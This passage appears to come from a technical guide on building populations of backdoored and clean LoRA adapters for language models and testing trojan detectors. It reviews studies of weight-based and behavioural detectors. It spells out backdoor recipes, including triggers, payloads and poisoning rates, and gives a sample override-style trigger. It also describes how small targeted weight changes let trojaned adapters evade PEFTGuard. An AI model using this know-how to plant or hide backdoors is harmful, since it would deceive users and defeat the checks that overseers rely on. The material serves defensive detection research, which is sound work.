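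The builder should keep these models in the clean half, because buyers will receive similar ones, and record any shortcuts found in testing. TrojAI's evaluators found that false alarms sometimes depended on how much adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) a clean model had undergone. If only one half of the population includes such training, it becomes another artefact.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on examples that all shared one theme left clear signs of that theme in the models' internal activity, even on unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data greatly reduced these signs, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. If the builder adds such data, the clean and trojaned models in a pair should receive the same rows.

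### A design with 192 adapters

In TrojAI's first image round, the evaluators deliberately varied the architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned images. They let the trigger's colour and number of sides vary at random and recorded the values. The design below applies the same approach to LoRA adapters for a single 7-billion-parameter base model.

The adapters come in 48 sets of four, one set for each combination of four tasks, three ranks, two learning rates and two training lengths. The four adapters in a set share those settings and a random seed. Two contain different trojans, one has a harmless rule, and one trains on the unaltered data.

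| Factor | Levels | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Type of adapter | Trojaned; harmless rule; unaltered data | 96; 48; 48 |
| Task | Four datasets of 20,000 rows | 48 each |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 | 64 each |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0001, 0.0002 | 96 each |
| Training length | One pass, two passes | 96 each |
| Seed | A different one for each set | 4 each |
| Trigger, trojaned only | Rare string, common phrase, file path, topic | 24 each |
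| Payload, trojaned only | Fixed sentence, advertisement, switch to German, false answer | 24 each |
| Response, harmless rule only | Fixed notice, reading suggestion, table, short summary | 12 each |
| Rewritten rows | 1,000; none | 144; 48 |

Every set contains two trojaned and two clean adapters, so neither the task nor any training setting predicts the label. The builder can also distribute the trojans so that each trigger type and each payload appears equally often with every task, rank, learning rate and training length. Each of the 16 combinations of trigger and payload then occurs six times. The harmless rule should use the same type of trigger as one of the trojans in its set, and its response should be about as long as that trojan's payload.

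The number of rewritten rows is deliberately unbalanced. A detector that responded only to whether the data had been altered would have an AUC of 0.75 on the whole population, but only 0.5 against the harmless-rule adapters. If some rank-8 trojans turn out too weak, the builder can rewrite more rows and retrain the two trojaned adapters and the harmless-rule adapter in that set.

At the earlier estimate of 0.19 GPU-hours per pass, the whole population would take about 55 GPU-hours and cost $150, probably much less than the labour of writing and testing 16 types of trojan. Adapters in the same set are closely related, so the 48 sets are a better guide to the sample size than the 192 adapters.

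The design leaves out other base models, trojans planted during pretraining, direct weight edits and suppliers who hide the trojan from a weight-based detector. It also leaves out full fine-tunes. Adding them would take only 16 more sets, or 64 models, because full fine-tuning has no rank to vary. At 14 GB per model, the full fine-tunes would need about 0.9 TB of storage, compared with about 18 GB for all 192 adapters.

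## What detectors trained on adapter populations have achieved

Three studies have tested trojan detectors on populations of LoRA adapters for language models, and all three report perfect or nearly perfect scores. Those scores come from adapters that differ from the ones used to build the detectors only in details such as the random seed or the sample of training data. Results are much less consistent when the base model, the trigger or the training method changes.

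### Twenty numbers from one layer

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, covers Llama 3.2 3B, and a revised version adds a Qwen and a Gemma model of similar size. For each base model, the researchers trained 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters to build the detector and tested it on another 50 of each. Half of the trojans respond to a rare word and half to a phrase or pattern. The trigger appears in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples.

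All the adapters have rank 16 and target layer 21. For each of that layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), the detector forms the update ΔW = BA, finds its singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ₁₆, and computes five statistics.

| Statistic | Formula | Expected effect of a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Higher |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + … + σ₁₆²) | Higher |
| Energy concentration | E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆) | Higher |
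| Entropy | H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, with pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆) | Lower |
| Kurtosis | Average of (w − w̄)⁴ / s⁴ over the entries w of ΔW, with mean w̄ and standard deviation s | Higher |

The last column is based on the idea that a trojan, because it is a simple rule, should add one strong direction to the update, while an ordinary task needs many weaker ones.

The researchers put the 20 numbers on a common scale by subtracting a mean from each and dividing by a standard deviation, both taken from the training adapters. A logistic regression then turns the standardised numbers into a probability.

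The earlier version added the four updates together, so it had only five numbers per adapter. It correctly classified 49 of the 50 clean test adapters and 48 of the 50 trojaned ones. The revised version kept the updates separate and classified all 100 correctly on each of the three base models.

The earlier version also includes a worked example that can't be a real measurement. It gives a trojaned adapter a σ₁ of 8.5, an E of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. If 8.5 is 92% of the sum of the singular values, the others add up to 0.74, and the norm can't exceed about 8.5. The example was probably meant only to illustrate the arithmetic.

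### What the perfect score covers

Fifty clean adapters are too few to show that a detector's false alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would still flag none of the 50 about one time in 20.

The test adapters are also very similar to the training adapters. They use new seeds and slices of data, but the same two trigger types and the same kind of payload. In the earlier version, the clean test adapters cover four of the eight tasks in the clean training set. Task differences between the clean and trojaned adapters may also have helped the detector.

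The fixed "HACKED" payload could have made the trojans unusually easy to find, but only when enough of the data was poisoned. At a 5% poisoning rate, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could often read the payload from the 20 tokens that the update's top direction favoured most. The first "HACK" token ranked 4.8 on average at 5%, 9.6 at 3% and 20.4 at 1%, with a missing token counted as 21. The payload was almost never readable at 1%, so if the test set had the same mix of poisoning rates, the detector must have used something else to catch the weakest trojans.

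The choice of layer also helped the detector somewhat. The researchers picked layer 21 because trojaned and clean adapters were easy to tell apart there, and a supplier has no reason to make the same choice. In a separate sweep, they scored separability by combining four measures, each rescaled so that its worst setting counts as 0 and its best as 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered less, and at layer 21 the score was 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. The rank 32 result undercuts the earlier version's claim that trojans blend into ordinary training noise at that rank.

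Each base has its own detector, and the study doesn't test any of them on another base. It also compares the statistics of 2,104 adapters across the three model families. The average cosine similarity was 0.32 between adapters for the same base and −0.15 between adapters for different bases, so the base influenced the statistics more than the trojan did. Even so, among pairs from different bases, adapters of the same type (both trojaned or both clean) were more alike than mixed pairs. Some part of the signature may be common to all three bases, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a detector. For a new base, the builder still has to train labelled adapters and fit the classifier again.

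### One statistic on three bases

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle tested much simpler detectors and then tried them on other models. His main population has 4 clean and 30 trojaned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The adapters label prompts as malicious or benign, and the trojan makes them label malicious prompts as benign if they begin with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which imitates a citation of an internet standard. Lelle used between 15 and 24 poisoned rows, with three seeds for each count. The average ASR rose from 31% with 15 rows to 94% with 24.

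The adapters change seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, or 196 matrices in all. For each matrix, Lelle computed the typical size of an entry in the update:

f = ‖BA‖ / √(d·k)

Here ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, and d and k are the numbers of rows and columns. The best detector was the standard deviation of the 196 values of f, which is high when training changes some matrices much more than others. In units of 10⁻⁴, it ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 among the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 among the trojaned ones. These ranges don't overlap, so the AUC was 1.000.

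Lelle computed 19 statistics and compared them on the same 34 adapters, so this result has no separate test set. Chance is still a poor explanation, because a meaningless statistic would rank all four clean adapters at one end only once in about 23,000 tries. The narrow margin is more worrying. The lowest trojaned adapter is only 1% above the highest clean one, while doubling the LoRA rank raises the values of clean adapters by more than 20%, so a threshold set at one rank fails at another. With a new threshold for each rank, the statistic still separated three clean from three trojaned adapters at both rank 8 and rank 32.

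The same statistic failed on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Lelle trained 4 clean and 19 trojaned adapters and the AUC fell to 0.65. The best of his other statistics reached 0.70 and could detect only 9 of the 19 trojaned adapters without a false alarm. Adapters trained with 15 poisoned rows had an average ASR of 96%, three times as high as on the smaller model, yet their average value on the first statistic was 6.13 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for the clean adapters.

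The random seed explains most of the variation at 7 billion parameters.

| Seed | Poisoned rows | Range of the statistic, × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | 5.73–6.00 |
| 2 | 0 to 15 | 6.14–6.38 |
| 42 | 0 to 50 | 6.23–6.42 |

Every adapter with seed 1 scored below every adapter with seed 2 or 42, whether or not it had a trojan. A population with a single seed would have hidden this problem.

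On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of f was again almost useless, with an AUC of 0.56, but four other statistics, including the average of f, each separated three clean adapters from three trojaned ones perfectly. This is weak evidence, as Lelle acknowledges. With so few adapters, a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other. If he tried all 19 statistics again, about two should have succeeded by chance, and because several of them measure nearly the same thing, a lucky result for one would tend to repeat in the others.

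### Where the trojan is in the adapter

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and an MLP part that processes each word separately. In the 1.5-billion-parameter adapters, poisoning enlarged the updates to the MLP matrices by 1.9% to 2.9% on average, and the updates to the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%.

Lelle also tested which matrices produce the payload. He ran a trojaned adapter on prompts with the trigger and replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with outputs recorded from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced the ASR from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%. The experiment used only one trojaned and one clean adapter, but it suggests this trojan worked mainly through the MLP.

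The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines only attention matrices, and PADBench, the collection of 13,300 adapters from Sun and colleagues, contains only adapters that change attention. If training can change only attention, any trojan it adds has to act through attention. Many suppliers also adapt the MLP, and a detector that ignores the MLP might miss most of the trojan's trace.

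### Testing behaviour instead of weights

Lelle's second detector runs the adapter. For each of about 20 phrases, it adds the phrase to the start of each prompt in a malicious set and records r, the share of those prompts that the adapter labels benign. Its two scores are the average r over all the phrases and the gap between the highest r and that average, which is large if one phrase gets many more prompts labeled benign than the rest do.

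On the main population, both scores had an AUC of 1.000, even after Lelle removed the true trigger from the list. The list still contained other citations of internet standards, and the adapters had learned to respond to almost any of them. When he removed those as well, the AUCs fell to 0.91 and 0.93. The detector then missed four or five of the 30 trojaned adapters, all trained on fewer than 20 poisoned rows.

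Unlike the weight statistics, this detector worked on other bases with the same threshold, which marks an adapter as suspicious if the gap exceeds 0.025. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was 0.016 for a clean adapter and 0.38 to 0.85 for six trojaned ones. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was 0.012 for a clean adapter and 0.17 to 0.60 for three trojaned ones. The threshold probably works across bases because the gap measures a share of prompts, which doesn't depend on the size of a model's weights. A clean classifier on any base should let through roughly the same few malicious prompts whatever phrase comes first.

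The evidence about false alarms is limited because each new base had only one clean adapter in this test. Another clean adapter, which Lelle trained on the original 1.5-billion-parameter base for a later experiment, had a gap of 0.031 and would have set off a false alarm.

The success on Llama was also partly luck. The Qwen adapters had learned to respond to "RFC", but the Llama adapters had learned to respond to "per", the first word of the trigger. Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a harmless control, activated the two strongest Llama trojans on 85% to 90% of prompts. Many phrases on the list happened to begin with "per", so the detector found these trojans easily.

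A different trigger removed that advantage. Lelle trained three more 1.5-billion-parameter adapters to respond to "system override authorized by admin token A7X", with ASRs of 67% to 90%. When the list contained nothing similar to this trigger, their gaps were between 0.019 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter. The average of r did slightly better and clearly flagged two of the three.

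The method also requires the buyer to guess the payload. That is easy for a filter whose obvious failure is to let malicious prompts through, but much harder for a general assistant that might insert advertisements or give false answers. However, the builder needs only clean adapters to set the threshold.

Hugging Face lists 32 public models linked to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, including one of the trojaned adapters, so other researchers can test their own detectors on at least some of this population.

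### A classifier that reads the whole update

The weights of larger models may still contain evidence, even though Lelle's weight statistics failed at 7 billion parameters. He reduced each adapter to a single number, while PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues' detector, uses every entry of the update and trains on hundreds of adapters.

Sun and colleagues mostly changed one part of the recipe at a time, so PADBench has far less variety than its size suggests.

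| Part of PADBench | Adapters |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with one toxic-output dataset; training method, rank or adapted matrices vary | 5,800 |
| Llama 2 7B with four other datasets | 3,500 |
| Five other language models with the same toxic-output dataset | 2,500 |
| RoBERTa, an image classifier and an image-and-text model | 1,500 |

About 70% of the adapters share one base model, and 56% of the trojaned ones have the same trojan, which produces toxic text when the prompt includes a sentence with the words "Manchester United". Most settings have 250 clean and 250 trojaned adapters. The trojaned ones were trained on data that was 5% poisoned, and the usual LoRA rank is 256, much higher than in the other two studies.

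For each layer, PEFTGuard multiplies out BA for the query and value matrices. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, which gives a stack of 64 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096, with about 1.07 billion numbers in total. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole stack, shrinks it, and a small neural network then classifies the adapter as clean or trojaned. For each setting, Sun and colleagues train a new classifier on 360 adapters, validate it on 40 and test it on the remaining 100.

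On Llama 2 7B, accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every dataset and type of trigger, and AUC was at least 0.98. Separate classifiers for the other language models did equally well. The method also worked with fewer adapters than were available. With 100 training examples, accuracy on the toxic-output trojan was still 97%, and with 200 it reached 100%.

Sun and colleagues also tried the probe-based detector of Xu and colleagues. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on sentiment adapters for RoBERTa, but only 0.51 on the toxic-output adapters for Llama 2, where PEFTGuard scored 1.000. In Lelle's comparison, a behavioural detector had done better than detection from weights, but it relied on knowing what a harmful answer would look like and on having phrases similar to the trigger.

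Detection seems to depend on fine detail in the weights. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring values, the AUC for the news-classification adapters fell from 0.996 to 0.74. A detector that depends on such detail may also depend on the random seed. Sun and colleagues say they drew a new sample of data for each adapter, but they don't mention changing the seed. If they never changed it, the updates would be much easier to compare than those of an unknown supplier.

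### New ranks, methods and triggers

A PEFTGuard classifier trained on adapters of rank 256 had an accuracy of at least 96% and an AUC of at least 0.995 at eight other ranks, from 8 to 2,048. The classifier needs no adjustment for rank because the product BA has the same dimensions at every rank.

The classifier also worked on three variants of LoRA, with 99% to 100% accuracy. On a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, its AUC was 0.000, meaning that every clean adapter received a higher trojan score than every trojaned one. Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank leaves a different pattern in the weights. Low rank alone can't explain the failure, because the adapters for one of the successful variants also had a rank of 8.

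The AdaLoRA trojans barely worked, with an average ASR of 11%. Sun and colleagues included weak trojans on purpose, because even a low ASR can be dangerous when the payload is toxic text. A new classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters still identified the trojaned ones with 100% accuracy. It may have detected half-learned trojans, but there is reason to suspect that it detected training on toxic answers, whether or not the trigger had any effect.

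Detection was harder when the trigger type changed between training and testing. The table gives the AUC for four trigger types in the news-classification adapters. Each row is the type a classifier was trained on, and each column is the type it was tested on.

| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Unusual sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.996 | 0.851 | 0.892 | 0.965 |
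| Rare word | 0.670 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.662 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 0.845 | 0.828 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 0.718 | 0.795 | 0.849 | 1.000 |

The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.82 on unfamiliar triggers, so they learned something that different triggers have in common. This would have helped a buyer little, because accuracy in most of these tests was between 50% and 64%. The classifiers scored many trojaned adapters higher than the clean ones, but their decision thresholds were poorly placed to separate the two groups.

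Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on the fourth type of trigger to between 90% and 95% by training on the other three types at once, using contrastive learning, and averaging the weights of three trained classifiers. Contrastive learning teaches the classifier to represent adapters with the same label in similar ways.

Each ingredient's contribution was measured for one of the four triggers, unusual sentence structure. A detector trained on three trigger types with both averaging and contrastive learning reached 91% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 68% without averaging and to 74% without contrastive learning. With only two trigger types, it was at most 59%, even with both techniques. This supports spending a limited budget on more recipes, although the evidence comes from a single task.

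All four types of trigger in this experiment had the same payload, which labels a news item as "World". Sun and colleagues don't report what happens when the payload or task changes, or when a classifier trained on adapters for one base model is applied to adapters for another. They note that a base with different dimensions requires a new classifier. Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B have the same number of layers and the same size of attention matrix, so a classifier for one could take adapters for the other as input. PADBench already contains adapters for both, so testing this transfer would take little work.

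### Evading a detector

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against an attacker who does. They assumed this attacker could train a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data, use the copy to find small weight changes that would lower an adapter's score, and then submit the altered adapter to the original detector.

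Targeted changes to the weights let trojaned adapters escape detection, while random noise never did. One method, which changed each weight by at most 0.001, let 65% of trojaned sentiment adapters escape. Their average accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 97%, and the average ASR over all the altered adapters was 79%. Even if the adapters that were still detected had an ASR of 100%, those that escaped would have averaged about 67%. Larger changes let every adapter escape but reduced the average ASR to between 41% and 46%.

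Sun and colleagues conclude that PEFTGuard is robust because evasion damages the trojan or the adapter. That conclusion seems too generous, since an attacker could alter many adapters and publish only those that evade detection and still work. The attack depends on access to similar training data, which PADBench makes public. A builder who releases a population for research should therefore keep another private for screening.

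Later work also covers adapters whose training no single supplier controls. *IndexGuard* (2026) studies adapters that many parties train together by sending updates to a central server, and describes reliable defences for that setting as largely an open problem.

### What each study changed

| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle, weight statistic | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
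| Adapters behind the main result | 500 for training and 100 for testing, per base | 34, with no separate test set | 400 for training and 100 for testing, per setting |
| What differed between adapters with the same label | Seed, data; clean task; trigger type and poisoning rate | Seed; number of poisoned rows | Sample of data |
| Main result | 100% accuracy | AUC 1.000 | 98–100% accuracy |
| New base | Not tested | AUC 0.65 and 0.56 | Not tested |
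| New rank | Not tested with the final detector | Statistic works, threshold fails | AUC 0.995 or higher |
| New training method | Not tested | Not tested | AUC 1.000 on three methods, 0.000 on one |
| New trigger type | Not tested | Not tested | Average AUC 0.82 |
| New payload | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The perfect scores show that a detector can recognise new adapters made in the same way as those it was trained on, sometimes after training on only one or two hundred. This would be useful against an attacker who downloads a public poisoning dataset and runs a standard script, because a defender can build a population with the same dataset and script. A more careful attacker would use a new trigger, a new payload and different training settings together, and none of the three studies tested a weight-based detector against that combination.

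## Testing whether the detector learned the trojan or the recipe

Detectors have scored almost perfectly on adapters made with familiar recipes. A builder can check whether such a detector recognises trojans or only recipes by testing it first on models made with entirely unfamiliar recipes, then on models with only one unfamiliar trigger, payload or setting, and finally on models with no trojan. Most of these tests reuse models from the population, and the rest need a few hundred extra adapters.

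### Splitting by recipe

The simplest way to test a detector is to set aside a fifth of the models at random. If the population has 50 adapters from each recipe, the detector trains on about 40 from each and is tested on the rest. A high score then shows only that it can recognise another run of a recipe it was trained on, as in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*.

To split by recipe, the builder puts all the models from one recipe in either the training set or the test set. In a matched design, trojaned adapters and the clean ones that share their settings go in the same set. The builder must also use only the training recipes to make any choice based on results, such as which layer to examine or where to set the alarm threshold.

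The precision of the score depends on the number of recipes in the test. The builder can estimate this precision by repeatedly drawing whole recipes at random, with replacement, and recalculating the AUC each time. Drawing individual models instead would make the score look more precise than it is.

Scores on the training models can't replace these tests. Reese and colleagues describe how one team in TrojAI's fourth image round made three submissions in a row that did very well on the training models but poorly on the test models. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but well enough on the test models to meet the round's target.

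### Leaving out one factor at a time

A split by recipe may still put every trigger type and every payload in both the training and test sets. The next step is to hold out one trigger type or payload completely, train the detector on the remaining models and test it on the held-out ones. The builder repeats this for each factor in the population.

| Left out of training | What a large drop in AUC would suggest |
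|---|---|
| One type of trigger | The detector relies on traces of particular triggers |
| One payload | It relies on what the trojan makes the model write, such as a fixed string |
| One learning rate, training length or rank | It relies on the size or shape of the update, which these settings also affect |
| One construction method, such as full fine-tuning or direct editing | It relies on how that method changes the weights |
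| One base model | It relies on weight positions or scales that belong to the base |

The 192-adapter design described earlier has four trigger types, one of which is a topic. To leave topic triggers out of training, the builder divides the 48 sets into four groups of 12. The detector trains on three groups, without their topic trojans, and is tested on the topic trojans and all the clean adapters in the fourth. After four rounds, each with a different test group, the detector has been tested on all 24 topic trojans and all 96 clean adapters. The builder must also remove any harmless-rule adapters that respond to a topic from the training groups. Otherwise, the detector could learn that a topic trigger indicates a clean model.

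AUC could also drop because leaving out a trigger type removes a quarter of the trojaned training models, or because topic trojans are harder to detect even for a detector that has seen them. The builder can check both by training a second detector that keeps the topic trojans and leaves out the same number of other trojaned models, then testing it on the same adapters. The difference between the two detectors' scores is the part of the drop caused by not having seen topic trojans in training.

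The AUC alone can overstate a detector's usefulness, as PEFTGuard's results on unfamiliar triggers showed, because the buyer also needs a threshold that works. The builder should fix the threshold on the training recipes and report, alongside the AUC, how many unfamiliar clean and trojaned models the detector classifies correctly at that threshold.

### New triggers

Huster and colleagues got the best result on an unfamiliar trigger, using small networks trained on clothing images. One trigger was a checkerboard, which changes the picture little in total, and the other was a watermark, which changes no single pixel by much. They trained each detector on networks with one trigger and half of the clean networks, then tested it on networks with the other trigger and the remaining clean networks.

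| Network | Checkerboard to watermark | Watermark to checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These AUCs are for sorted weights. The gap between 1.0 and 0.83 is a reason to test in both directions. The networks were small and their trojans always worked, so this is a favourable case.

Linear weight classification did much worse in TrojAI's round 13, on object detection, where the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. It scored only 0.52, and none of the seven versions that Huster and colleagues tried exceeded 0.56.

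The detector was also confident in its wrong answers. TrojAI measured this with cross-entropy, for which lower is better. The standard version of the detector scored 1.14, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

The trojans in round 13 were detectable, since one competing method that tried to reconstruct the trigger reached an AUC of 0.93. Reese and colleagues report that a detector based on weight gradients, from a team at SRI International, scored only 0.51, and they suggest that the variety of triggers may have left inconsistent traces in the weights. But the trigger was not the only thing that changed between training and test, so the round's results don't establish which change made the weight-based detectors fail. Leaving out one factor at a time would identify it.

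### Moving detectors between rounds

TrojAI's evaluators also ran each detector submitted to image round 2, 3 or 4 on the models from the other two rounds. Not all of these detectors were meta-classifiers, but teams had developed each one for a particular round.

Two teams did well on round 2. Detectors from the team that included Purdue and Rutgers carried over slightly to round 3 and poorly to round 4, while SRI's carried over slightly to both. A team from ARM and UC San Diego did well on round 3, but its detectors failed on rounds 2 and 4. The Purdue and Rutgers team had several round 3 detectors that still worked on round 2, but none that worked well on round 4.

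By round 4, that team had detectors that also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as progress towards more general detectors. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the team had already worked on the earlier rounds and could use what it had learned. Only tests of a detector from an earlier round on a later one resemble a buyer's situation, and no detector did well in those.

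### Training intensity

In 2024, Yan and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a meta-classifier just by changing ordinary training settings. They planted trojans in RoBERTa at three levels of intensity.

| Intensity | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | ASR reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | ASR reached 70% |
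| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes |

The meta-classifier's reference population used TrojAI's usual training settings. On a hate-speech dataset, a change in training intensity reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0%. It performed worst on aggressively trained models, whose weight statistics were far from anything in its population. The learning rate for these models was only slightly above TrojAI's usual maximum of 0.00004, so the 200 passes over the training data were probably the main cause of the shift.

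Yan and colleagues also tested two detectors that search for the trigger. Aggressive and conservative training each made the trojans harder to find than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons, which spanned two datasets, three types of trigger and all three detectors. Adding more intensely trained models to the population would therefore address the aggressive case but not the conservative one.

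The main experiment measured detection only on trojaned models, so it doesn't show how the meta-classifier would have classified clean models that had also trained for 200 passes. If it had labeled those clean too, it would have been insensitive to everything outside its usual range. If it had flagged them, its detections would have depended on the training settings. A builder who repeats this test should include clean models at every training intensity.

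TrojAI's evaluators found the same sensitivity to learning rate and training length using a different method. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree to predict from a model's recipe whether the detector would classify the model correctly. Batch size also had a significant effect.

A builder can do the same with any detector's errors, but has to check how many models are behind each accuracy figure. In one reinforcement-learning round, 17 detectors judged 48 models, and their accuracy for one trigger pattern was 29%. That figure comes from 17 verdicts, apparently all on a single model.

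### Weak trojans

A change in training settings can also leave a trojan that works only some of the time. Reese and colleagues tested old detectors on trojaned models that NIST had rejected because their trojans were too weak, and got mixed results.

The first test used question-answering models from round 15. To enter the official round, a trojaned model had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how well its triggered answers matched the payload. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024 to see how well it could tell the rejected models from the original clean ones. The median AUC fell by less than 0.05.

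The second test used language models from the April 2024 round. Four teams' detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, but on 12 models whose triggers all had an ASR below 95%, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

Twelve models are too few to rank the four detectors reliably. If the comparison used the round's six clean models, guessing would give an AUC with a standard deviation of 0.15. Still, a detector that separated weak trojans from clean models would not have fallen from an AUC of 1.0 to about 0.5. The official test set contained only strong trojans, so the teams couldn't tell from it how their detectors would handle weaker ones.

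### New payloads and new bases

The closest thing to a payload test on large language models is TrojAI's change from fixed responses in its April 2024 round to advertisements in its October 2024 round. No detector in the October round reached an AUC of 0.6, and the detectors' cross-entropy was above 1.0, so they too were confidently wrong. The payload may not be the only reason, because the teams had few training models and other things also changed between the rounds. But a detector that worked by finding a fixed response would be expected to fail this way.

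Before leaving out a payload or a base model, the builder has to check that the trojans in the test models work. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted several kinds of trojan in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no regular pattern in which ones worked.

| Payload | Worked well | Worked poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with requests the model should refuse | 8 and 12 billion | 4 billion and below |
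| Wrong classification | 1, 4, 7, 12 and 70 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
| Steering the sentiment of answers | 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion | 7 and 70 billion |

Testing a detector on a new base model could be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was the model most susceptible to the compliance trojan, but its classification trojan had an ASR of only 2% to 15%. A detector might score near 0.5 on such classification models because most of them have no working trojan to find.

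Dropping the failures would remove all sentiment trojans at 7 and 70 billion parameters, so leaving out those bases would also change the mix of payloads. It is better to adjust the recipe until the trojan works on every base, or to compare bases only on payloads that work on all of them.

Compliance trojans need an extra check because some models comply without the trigger. At 8 and 12 billion parameters, *ToxScreen* measured an ASR of 72% to 82% with single-token and meaning-based triggers, but compliance without the trigger was 23% to 45%. The trigger could therefore have added as little as 27 percentage points.

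A new construction method can reverse a detector's scores, as AdaLoRA did for PEFTGuard. An AUC near zero means the features still separate the two classes, but the trained detector scores clean adapters as more suspicious than trojaned ones. Refitting the classifier on labelled adapters corrects this, but a buyer with one suspect adapter has no labels for refitting.

### Comparing the detector with simple norms

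A classifier whose only inputs are the norms of the weight matrices is a useful baseline, because norms depend on training length and learning rate. The builder trains it on the same models as the full detector and runs the same tests on both.

If the size-only baseline matches the full detector on familiar recipes and both fail on new learning rates, the detector was probably measuring how much each model had been trained. If both still work on new learning rates, the trojan itself may enlarge the update, and the baseline is enough. If only the full detector still works, it is using something other than the size of the update. The builder can confirm this by rescaling every update to the same norm and retraining the detector.

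Huster and colleagues report similar results for TrojAI's 2022 image-classification round. The average norm of a model's weights was useless for detection, with 50% accuracy, and their random forest on the norms of separate blocks reached only 64%. Their full detector still had an AUC of 0.99, even though it first divides each block by its standard deviation, which removes nearly all information about the norm. Most of the evidence in that round was therefore in the pattern of the weights rather than their size.

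For adapters, however, the best weight statistic in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* is calculated from norms, so there is no detector more complex than the baseline to compare it with.

### Predicting the recipe from clean models

The builder can also measure how well the exact features the detector uses predict the recipe when no trojan is present. Using only the clean models, the builder trains a separate classifier on those features for each factor in the recipe, such as the rank or the learning rate.

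In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman and Lim (2024) trained networks that use LoRA weights to predict attributes of the fine-tuning data, whether particular data was in the training set, and the adapted model's accuracy on other tasks.

If a classifier can predict the learning rate from clean models, the detector could use the learning rate too, but this doesn't show that it does. Using it wouldn't help if learning rates are balanced across clean and trojaned models. The test is most useful for identifying factors that the builder has to balance and then examine further. If the classifier can't predict a factor even with plenty of models, that factor is unlikely to explain the detector's score.

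The adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* are a simple example. Travis Lelle's main statistic measures how unevenly training changes the model's matrices, and it has these ranges at three LoRA ranks.

| LoRA rank | Clean adapters, × 10⁻⁵ | Trojaned adapters, × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |

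This one number identifies the rank of clean adapters without error, and within each rank it perfectly separates clean from trojaned adapters. In a population with three clean and three trojaned adapters of each rank, the AUC would fall to 0.67, because every trojaned rank-8 adapter scores below every clean adapter of a higher rank. If all the trojaned adapters had rank 32 and all the clean ones had rank 8, the AUC would be 1.0 even if the trojans had no effect on the weights.

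An adapter's settings file normally states its rank, so the buyer can easily choose the right threshold. The learning rate and the number of steps may be impossible to find out.

### Placebo pairs

A placebo pair is two clean models that differ in one part of the recipe. For example, the builder can train both on the same data with the same seed but use a different learning rate for each. The builder then runs the detector on both models without retraining it. Unlike the previous test, this shows whether the detector responds to the recipe.

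If the learning rate has no effect, the detector should give the higher score to the faster-trained model in about half of the pairs. With 20 pairs, that model would score higher in 15 or more, or in five or fewer, by chance 4% of the time. Testing eight factors would require 320 adapters, which would cost about $170 in computing at the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model. With eight tests, there is a 28% chance that at least one looks positive by accident, so the builder should repeat any positive result with new pairs.

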